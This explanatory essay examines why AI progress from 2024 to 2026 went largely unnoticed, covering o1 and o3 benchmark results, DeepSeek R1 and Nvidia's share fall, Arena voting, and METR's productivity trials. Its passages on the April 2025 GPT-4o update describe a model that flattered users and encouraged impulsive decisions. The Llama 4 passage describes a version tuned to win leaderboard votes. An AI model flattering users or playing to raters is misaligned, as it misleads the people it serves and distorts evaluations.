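By autumn 2024, no newer model had drawn a public reaction like the one to ChatGPT or GPT-4. In November, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had run into problems with their next models, and many articles declared that AI progress had hit a wall. Yet between September and December OpenAI published some of the largest gains in test scores since GPT-4, and few people outside the field reacted. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched the scores OpenAI had published in September. A week later, worries about R1 set off the largest one-day loss of market value for any company up to then.

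### The reports of a stall

The November reports were about scaling, the practice of improving a base model by training a larger one on more data. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, who quote him in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), accept that several companies had trained larger models without releasing them, but dispute that this proves a limit to scaling. They say the training runs may have failed for technical reasons, or the companies may still have been tuning the models. They also note that Sutskever had needed investors to believe in scaling while he was at OpenAI, and that he now ran a start-up with far less money to spend on it.

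Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told TIME (*Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, 2024) that each tenfold increase in scale had required new innovations, and that this did not mean progress would slow overall. The evidence therefore supported the fairly narrow claim that larger base models were bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped. Many readers probably concluded more broadly that AI had stopped improving, which matched their own experience of chatbots.

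The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, had believed something close to the broader claim. In June 2024 he wrote that he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4 and predicted that the next generation would disappoint. He withdrew this view in a January 2025 post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, mainly because of OpenAI's new models.

### What o1 and o3 scored

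On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one failed. Its scores rose with more of this training and with more computation spent on each answer.

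OpenAI first released an early version of o1, called o1-preview, and then released o1 itself in December. It announced o3 on 20 December but did not release it until April 2025. The table compares these models with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time. The figures for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 come from OpenAI's September post, except o1's SWE-bench score, which is calculated from the 22.8-point lead over o1 that OpenAI reported for o3. The figures for o3 come from Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*.

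| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong US school students (%) | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions (%) | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 87.7 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,727 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real open-source software (%) | – | – | 48.9 | 71.7 |
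| MMLU (%) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 | – |

The AIME and GPQA scores for the first three models are majority votes over 64 answers, which ordinary users would not collect. With a single answer, o1 scored 74.4% on AIME and GPT-4o scored 9.3%, so the gain doesn't depend on the voting. The gain was small on MMLU, the best-known test. GPT-4o had already scored 88%, compared with about 67% for ChatGPT, and neither version of o1 improved on GPT-4o by more than 4.3 points.

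Lovely (2025), in the TIME essay *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, traces earlier scores on two of these tests. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 4.4% a year before o3 and had reached about 55% by the start of December, so o3 contributed about a quarter of the year's rise. Lovely credits much of the progress in programming to better harnesses around the models. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI's September 2026 review rates it "Flawed". On the hardest GPQA questions, the best model of June 2023 barely beat chance. o1 was the first to beat human experts, who score about 70%, and o3 scored 87.7%, leaving little room to distinguish later models.

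OpenAI said that o3 solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of several hundred advanced problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. The previous best was about 2%, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI used 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98%. François Chollet, who created the test, called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase" in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, but he also wrote that he did not think o3 was a general AI.

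Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether these gains amounted to a change of pace. It fitted several kinds of curve to early results on four measures, used each curve to predict the following months, then added the next result and repeated the process. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so these models brought a measured jump.

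The jump was probably narrower than those three measures suggest. They rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, which also makes these subjects suitable for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to write working code without tools. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, though there was only about a year of earlier results for comparison. The size of the jump also depends on the starting point. METR's time horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, compared with the eightfold growth that a seven-month doubling time predicts.

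### How far to trust the o3 announcement

OpenAI's FrontierMath result for o3 was harder to check than its scores for o1 because nobody outside the company and its partners could run o3. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledges that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and commissioned 300 of its problems, and that Epoch AI had not said so clearly enough. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before the announcement. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI kept a separate set private.

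When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test and got a score of about 10%, roughly five times the previous best but well under half of the 25% OpenAI had announced (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the two tests may have used different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other, so the results need not contradict each other. ARC Prize said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and smaller than the one it had tested in December, and a member of OpenAI's staff said the company had optimised it for speed and everyday use. The public therefore never received the model announced in December, and people who ignored the announcement missed somewhat less than its scores implied.

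### Why few people saw the gains

The main reason is that few people have tasks like these. On school competition mathematics, the success rate p rose from about 9% to 74%, which would exceed the usefulness threshold for almost any user with such problems. For an email or a recipe, p was already high, so longer reasoning could add little.

In OpenAI's own results, o1's gains over GPT-4o were uneven across subjects. With a single answer per question, o1 scored 92.8% on GPQA physics against GPT-4o's 59.5%, but only 69.2% against 61.6% in biology. People who compared anonymous answers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. Narayanan and colleagues found the same pattern in exam results, with large gains in mathematics, physics and the US law school entrance test, small ones in biology and negligible ones in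 English. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that even a heavy user of ChatGPT is unlikely to benefit from a model that solves extremely abstract mathematics problems.

Users also had to wait while a reasoning model worked, and OpenAI at first offered o1-preview in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers. Developers paid six times as much per token (a word or part of a word) for o1-preview as for GPT-4o. Narayanan and colleagues noted in December 2024 that o1 still could not use the internet or run code. Altman later said that, before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model on a given day.

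OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning and showed users only a summary, citing user experience, competition and its wish to monitor the model. A user who asked an easy question waited longer for an ordinary answer and saw only a summary of the reasoning behind it. People who looked for the improvement did find it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reports that it was "surprisingly difficult" to write puzzles that o1 failed.

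### Invisible progress, or progress of little use

Lovely concluded in his TIME essay that AI was continuing to improve but that its progress had "become invisible to most people". Users still saw chatbots miscount the letters in "strawberry" while researchers were recording expert-level scores. He wrote that many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the weeks after its announcement, and that the *Wall Street Journal*, WIRED and the *New York Times* ran headlines suggesting a slowdown at about the same time. He feared that policymakers would stop paying attention because they could not see the improvement for themselves.

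Lovely had weaker evidence that the gains already mattered outside the tests. The longer version of his essay cited a paper by an MIT student reporting that materials scientists discovered 44% more materials with AI assistance. MIT concluded in May 2025 that the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion, and TIME later removed its reference to it. His other example, a METR experiment from November 2024, has held up better. AI agents outperformed human experts on machine learning tasks when both had the equivalent of two hours. With eight hours, the median expert did better than the agents, but the best agents still beat more than a third of the experts.

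Narayanan and colleagues published their essay two days before the o3 announcement and drew a different lesson from the public's indifference. They called the link between capability gains and real-world usefulness "extremely weak". A model may be able to do a task but fail too often to be left unsupervised, which they compared to a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. Companies then need years to build products around a capability, and customers take longer still to adopt them. Higher exam scores did not carry over to their own test, which asked agents to reproduce the results of research papers. An agent built on o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 24%, while one built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38%.

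Both sides agree that most users noticed nothing, but they disagree about what test scores are for. Lovely wants early warning, especially of systems that could automate AI research, so a capability matters even before people can use it conveniently. Narayanan and colleagues want to know how AI will affect society, which depends on products and habits.

For someone choosing a tool in December 2024, Narayanan and colleagues were closer to the truth. They were also less dismissive of the gains than their phrase suggests. They thought reasoning models did badly as agents because nobody had yet trained them with tools or adapted the harnesses to them. They considered this fairly straightforward to fix and thought that fixing it could bring significant new abilities. A policymaker who took the models' lack of immediate usefulness as proof of a stall would have missed this.

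### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters and run it. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Banca d'Italia economist Taboga (2026) compared the scores available at release. R1 was broadly level with o1 on mathematics and science and clearly ahead of the general-purpose models most people used. It did not raise the top scores on these tests, since OpenAI had published o1's scores four months earlier and had since announced higher ones for o3.

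The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), calls R1 a good model but "substantially behind the frontier", while Taboga describes it as close to the frontier. They differ mainly over whether to count unreleased models. R1 was near the top of the models on sale but behind what OpenAI had shown in December.

DeepSeek had worked on making the reasoning pleasant to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an earlier version, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before applying reinforcement learning, and later trained it to be more helpful. This resembled the tuning that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, but also shaped the model's intermediate steps.

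Users could then watch those steps in a free app. By early February, when *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) came out, the app was at the top of Apple's App Store charts in the UK, the US and China. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) counted posts on that social network that mentioned five families of AI models between January 2025 and August 2026. DeepSeek had the highest peak of the five, at the launch of R1, and then fell to a low, flat level. The sample was drawn from AI-related communities and academics, so the count is weak evidence about the general public, and posts that mentioned DeepSeek did not necessarily praise it.

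R1 was probably the first reasoning model that most people who tried the app had used, so they would have compared it with a free chatbot. If so, much of what impressed them was the gain that o1 had made in September. ChatGPT had similarly introduced people to GPT-3.5 months after that model went on sale. No survey asked R1's users what they had used before, so this explanation is an inference from how few people used reasoning models in ChatGPT.

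### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, lost about $589 billion in market value on 27 January, when its shares fell 17%. The Edge Singapore reported that this was the largest one-day loss in US stock-market history and more than twice the previous record, Nvidia's own $279 billion loss the previous September. The dollar figure partly reflects Nvidia's size. In percentage terms, the fall was the company's worst since March 2020.

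Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), written while the market was still open, described a low-cost Chinese model that could threaten US dominance. The prices suggest that investors were thinking more about cost. Taboga found that between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday, an index of semiconductor companies lost 9.1%, but Meta, which buys huge numbers of chips and develops its own models, gained 1.9%. Amazon was almost unchanged, Microsoft fell 2.1% and Alphabet fell 4.2%. If investors had mainly feared that American developers would lose to China, Meta should have fallen too. Taboga attributes the pattern to news about how much computing power AI would need, but it was also earnings season, and he does not claim to have isolated the effect of R1.

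In late December, a month before the fall, DeepSeek had already published a figure of $5.576 million for the computation used to train V3, R1's base model. A later peer-reviewed account added about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning. By comparison, the Stanford AI Index estimated training costs of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and trial runs, so it did not cover the full cost of developing the model. It was also mostly self-reported, and later analyses questioned it. The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 more than two years earlier and the whole field had since learned to train more efficiently.

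Mowshowitz thinks people overreacted to R1 partly because the "six million dollar model" story misled them about cost. He also points to the clean app, the visible reasoning that went viral, and a fresh style that made people overrate R1's quality. The timing was excellent, and advocates of open models amplified the excitement. He adds that DeepSeek saved time by following a path others had opened and by skipping safety testing. In his view, investors suddenly noticed facts that were already known and misunderstood others. He wrote this in August 2025 to argue that the same forces were then working in reverse against GPT-5, so he had a reason to stress how misleading they were. But the dates support his claim that some facts were already known, since Narayanan and colleagues had named R1 as an open competitor to o1 in December 2024, a month before its full release.

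### Which part of the reaction was reasonable

R1 lowered the price of using reasoning models. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Customers could see this difference on their bills, regardless of what DeepSeek had spent on training. Anyone could run the model, so competition also limited what hosting companies could charge. OpenAI cut its prices twice within days, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1*, and released a cheaper reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January.

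Narayanan and colleagues had complained that OpenAI's chart of o1's score against thinking time had no labels on one axis, and said that outsiders would need open models to learn how far the method could go. R1's open weights also gave outside researchers a strong model for such experiments.

R1 also made it reasonable to lower estimates of how far China lagged behind the United States. DeepSeek had matched o1's published scores four months after OpenAI announced o1, despite US restrictions on the export of advanced chips, which was hard to reconcile with a lag of a year or more. But four months understates the lag if OpenAI had finished o1 well before announcing it, and following a proven method is easier than finding it. On 29 January OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately distilled" its models, meaning trained on their outputs. The claim was unconfirmed at the time,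 but if it was true, R1 was weaker evidence of what DeepSeek could do without an American model to learn from.

The fall in Nvidia's shares is harder to defend. Cheaper answers reduce total spending on chips only if use of AI grows too little to offset the lower cost per answer, and reasoning models need far more computation per question than ordinary chatbots. Nvidia made a similar point the day its shares fell, praising R1 as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling" (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025). The company had an interest in that reading, but events have so far supported it. Taboga estimates that weekly use of OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 7.49 trillion a year later. Taboga also reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44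 billion for February to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

Investors in January 2025 could not have known those figures, and a model that was 27 times cheaper to use made future demand for chips less certain.

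## How well people judge AI models: blind votes and a timed trial, 2023 to 2026

Mowshowitz thought that a fresh style had made people overrate DeepSeek R1. If style can do that, an impression of a model may depend as much on the reader's taste as on the model. Researchers have tested people's judgment of AI by collecting votes from people who did not know which model had written an answer, and by timing programmers who thought AI was speeding them up.

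### How votes become a rating

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can continue a conversation with two unnamed models before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, opened the site in spring 2023, and it later became LMArena.

A model's Arena rating comes from its results against all its opponents. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other:

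chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's rating minus B's, and a tie counts as half a win. A wins about 53% of the time with a 20-point lead, about 64% with a 100-point lead and about 91% with a 400-point lead.

A lead of 100 points is a real improvement, but someone who compares the two models once will prefer the weaker one 36% of the time. If many people each made five comparisons, about a quarter of them would prefer the weaker model more often. Each person would need to make more than 30 comparisons to bring that share down to one in twenty. Few people compare models this way, because they ask a new model new questions and judge it against their memory of the old one.

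In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 240,000 votes and reported good agreement between the site's visitors and expert raters. LMSYS had been more cautious in May 2023, warning that ordinary visitors often cannot tell which answer to a hard question is better, and that they punish a refusal more than a subtle mistake. By its rough estimate, Google's PaLM 2 lost about a fifth of its battles by refusing to answer.

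The ratings depend only on differences between models, so they would not change if every model improved by the same amount. The "both are bad" button is the only part of the vote that records whether people find the answers good enough.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Users often complain that an AI assistant has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed it, as OpenAI did with the model behind ChatGPT between March and June 2023, but users may also have come to expect more. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to separate these explanations with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only votes on pairs of models that stay fixed, such as open-weight models and dated versions that a company promises not to alter.

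They assume that a voter accepts an answer if its quality, as the voter sees it, reaches a threshold r. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

where q_A and q_B are the perceived qualities of the two answers. With the models fixed, this can happen more often because r rises, because voters look more closely and notice more faults, or because something outside the voters, such as harder prompts, makes the answers worse. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier if either their threshold or their scrutiny has risen. To measure the change, they fitted

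chance of "both are bad" = α_p + β × (months since May 2023)

with a separate constant α_p for each pair p, so that β reflects only changing verdicts on the same two models.

The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), on an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that visitors had judged at least 50 times in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The rise was slower at first. For the same pair, the share was 6.5 points above its May 2023 level by December 2023 and 17.8 points above it by August 2024. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, so the 1.71 estimate mostly describes that year.

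The ranking held steady over the same months. Among 2024 votes that chose one answer over the other, the stronger model's share changed by 0.00 points a month. Given the uncertainty, its total change could have been up to 1.9 points either way, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share did fall in 2023, at one point by 9.4 points, but Arena then had few votes and a small set of early models. Chen and colleagues had expected rankings to be more stable than verdicts of "bad", because people can choose between two answers on a screen without having to remember a standard.

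Across the whole site, including models that changed, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the average rating of the models in use rose by 245 points. Chen and colleagues calculate that the models in use at the end would beat those in use at the start about 78% of the time. The typical visitor was therefore reading much better answers but voting "both are bad" about as often. The two months' shares are similar partly by chance, since the monthly share fell as low as 13.8% in between and was higher in August 2024 than in any other month.

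### Could something other than the voters have changed?

Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate in 28 ways. The rise was positive in all 28 and statistically significant in 27. They also followed individual voters. The table shows the most informative results.

| Possible cause | Test | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| – | main estimate | 1.71 |
| Harder or different prompts | control for language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
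| Harder or different prompts | easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Changes to Arena's page | compare votes only between one code change and the next | 1.03 |
| A surge of visitors in the last week | leave that week out | 1.56 |
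| Different people voting | same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different people voting | same voter and same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |

The evidence on prompts is weaker than it looks in the table. The public log contains no text, only labels such as language and AI-assigned difficulty tags, so two prompts with identical labels can differ a great deal. Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to account for the rise. That figure assumes that even complete information about the prompts would explain hardly any more of the votes. They also report a factor of 2.7 under a more generous assumption. The one result that wasn't significant came from prompts that recur often on the site, which are the nearest thing in the log to a fixed set of questions. That estimate, 1.61, was close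 to the main one, but there were too few votes to be sure of it.

Either supposedly fixed models changed over time, or people used them differently. Of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked, only eight gave answers of stable length. Answers from one GPT-4 version became about 4% shorter each month, while those from Meta's Llama 3 70B became about 6% longer. The share of answers that voters rejected rose less for the eight stable models, but it had also started lower. Relative to the average share, the rise was about the same, roughly a tenth a month.

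It is hardest to tell whether the same people became harsher, because the log identifies voters by scrambled network address. Many people at a university or office may share one address, and one person may vote from several, so some of the rise "within the same voter" could come from changes in who was using an address. Addresses that appeared over at least a month were only 6% of the total, though they accounted for 29% of the votes. People voting for the first time also became harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. They may have brought higher expectations from other AI products, or later visitors may have been different kinds of people.

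People were not harsher just after seeing a strong model, as they should have been if a voter's standard depended on the last answer they had read. The standard seems to have moved slowly, and it moved for all models at once. Seventeen of the eighteen models with the most votes showed a significant rise on their own pairs, averaging 1.40 points a month. The average fell to 0.19 when Chen and colleagues subtracted, for each model, the monthly changes they had measured on pairs without it.

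This makes a separate decline in each model very unlikely. It doesn't prove that better AI raised people's standards, because the models' average quality rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew during those months could also explain the result. The voters were also enthusiasts who chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots, and the log ends in August 2024. For these voters, though, rising standards are a plausible reason why an unchanged model seems to get worse and one that improves at the usual pace seems to stay the same.

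### Votes for style and flattery

In *Does style matter?* (August 2024), LMSYS asked why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. Presentation was part of the reason, and the ranking changed when LMSYS adjusted the ratings for it.

The style adjustment keeps a separate rating for each model but adds points for any difference in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists, according to Arena. In an invented example, A leads B by 60 points in the raw votes and usually writes longer answers, and a length difference of that size is worth 40 points across all pairs. The adjusted lead is 20 points, and A's expected share of wins falls from 59% to 53%. The method can overcorrect, because a longer answer sometimes contains more useful information. In 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter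 Too?* extended the adjustment to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds.

Meta showed in April 2025 how much a developer could gain from this. It released its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. That rating put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. He later realised that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released, though the announcement had mentioned an "experimental chat version". LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, and The Decoder (2025) found its answers consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version later ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

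LMArena changed its rules and said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that no rule had specifically forbidden customised versions, and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental on the site. Voters had picked the answers they liked, as Arena asked, and Meta had trained the model to produce such answers.

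Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard favoured large companies in general. They said that a few developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, that these companies received more of the voting data, and that the site had quietly removed many models. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4.

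Testing many versions and choosing the one with the highest rating inflates that rating, even if no version is better than the others. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each measured rating about 10 points from its true value, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the chosen version would gradually remove this error, but they would not remove a real advantage from learning what the site's voters like.

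LMArena's organisers disputed some of the paper's figures and rejected the charge of unfairness. They said they invited every developer to submit models, and that a company that chose to test more versions was not harming one that tested fewer. Their answer is reasonable on access but doesn't address the statistical complaint, since a best-of-27 result would be too high even if every company had tested 27 versions.

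Answers that please users can also mislead a company measuring its own product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

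The new version of GPT-4o had passed OpenAI's usual tests, none of which measured flattery, and people seemed to like it in a trial on a small share of users. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were good, a decision it now calls wrong. The testers' vague impression was better evidence than either the benchmark scores or the users' votes, perhaps because they had spent longer with the model. An answer that agrees with the user is pleasant to read once, and the harm becomes apparent only over many conversations. GPT-4o's manner still appealed to users, and some were attached enough to the model to protest when OpenAI replaced it that August.

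### GPT-4.5 and Karpathy's poll

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, two months before the flattering update. It was a very large model without o1's long reasoning, and OpenAI promoted it largely on how it felt to use. Altman called it "the first model that feels like talking to a thoughtful person" (Tom's Guide, *I just tested ChatGPT-4.5 vs ChatGPT-4o with 7 prompts*), and other early testers said they preferred its writing and judgment.

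Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, thought GPT-4.5's gains were limited for a model that took ten times the training computation of GPT-4. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes notes in which Karpathy recalled a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. They found some, but convincing ones were rare. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 82 points on Arena at the time, so the formula would predict about that much difficulty.

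Karpathy then posted five prompts, each with unlabelled answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and asked his followers to vote. GPT-4.5 received 56% of the votes on the first prompt, 43% on the second and 35% on the third, according to Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5*. Most voters preferred GPT-4o on four of the five prompts, while Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5 on all five.

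The poll is very weak evidence of which model is better. Everyone voted on the same five pairs of answers, so the effective sample size is five, however many people voted. A second attempt at the same prompts might also have produced a better joke or a worse poem. If the two models were equally good, GPT-4.5 would still lose at least four of the five prompts 19% of the time. If it were good enough to win 64% of prompts, as a 100-point lead would suggest, it would lose that many 6% of the time. The result makes it less likely that Karpathy's followers see a large advantage in GPT-4.5, but it can't distinguish a small advantage from none. Karpathy also chose the prompts, and his followers are not a representative sample of the public.

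The poll undermines the idea that anyone would recognise the improvement the testers described. The testers may have had better taste, or they may have known which model they were using and expected it to be better. Readers of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog also disagreed about the improvement. One argued that the fair comparison was with the original GPT-4, because OpenAI had since tuned GPT-4o for speed, price and benchmark scores. Another replied that a large jump from the original GPT-4 would also have been noticeable from memory, and this one wasn't.

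### Programmers who thought they were faster

Votes measure what people like, which can differ from what is useful. METR tested usefulness directly by timing people at work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintained large public software projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

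METR defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The programmers forecast −24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the programmers believed it had taken 80.

Outside experts did worse. METR described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, who predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

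The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. In terms of the usefulness threshold, V was small because they already knew the code well, and c was large because they had to check and repair the output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence for that explanation unclear.

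The trial had only sixteen programmers, and the 95% interval runs from +2% to +39%, so the true slowdown could have been slight. The programmers recorded their own times and knew whether they had AI. Only 44% had used Cursor before, though those who had were slowed down about as much. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI has more to offer. The gap of about 40 points between the measured effect and what the programmers believed is more important for judging the accuracy of people's impressions, and it would remain large even at the bottom of the interval.

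### The follow-up, and a survey

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trusted the method. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed the time taken by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten programmers who had taken part before, and by −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new ones. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

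METR nevertheless thinks the programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, because the trial was missing the tasks on which AI helps most. More programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

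Suppose that ten tasks would each take the same time without AI, and that AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%, but the trial finds none if programmers withhold those three tasks. Times had also become hard to record because some people worked on something else while an AI agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted on a forum in 2026, starts from an overall saving of about 6% and gets estimates from 5% to 25%, depending on its assumptions about the missing people and tasks. Some of those assumptions deliberately favour large savings.

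The refusals are some evidence that AI helps, since people gave up paid work to avoid working without it. But the programmers in the first trial were also keen on AI, and it slowed them down. The same doubt applies to developers' enthusiastic reports about the coding models of late 2025, most of which weren't based on timed work.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking about the value of their work as well as its speed, because AI can make people faster at tasks that were hardly worth doing. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. In retrospect, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, which measured a slowdown. These answers don't strictly contradict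 the trial, because the two groups did different work and the trial measured time rather than value.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the finished work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or just more cautious.

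## GPT-5, August 2025: on trend in the scores, received as a stall

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, when Arena's voters had been growing harder to please and many ChatGPT users had become attached to the flattering GPT-4o. GPT-5 set records on several tests, and its scores were close to what forecasters had expected from earlier trends. Within weeks, *New Scientist*, the *New Yorker* and the *Financial Times* were asking whether AI progress was slowing or had stalled.

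### The name and the promises

Much of the disappointment came from the expectations attached to the name GPT-5. Understanding AI notes that GPT-2 was the first model to write coherent paragraphs on many topics, that GPT-3 could take on new tasks without retraining, and that competitors needed a year to catch up with GPT-4. OpenAI had released its biggest advances since GPT-4 under other names. Understanding AI and Peter Wildeford, who forecasts AI progress, both say o1 should have been called GPT-5, while Obsolete says the same of o3.

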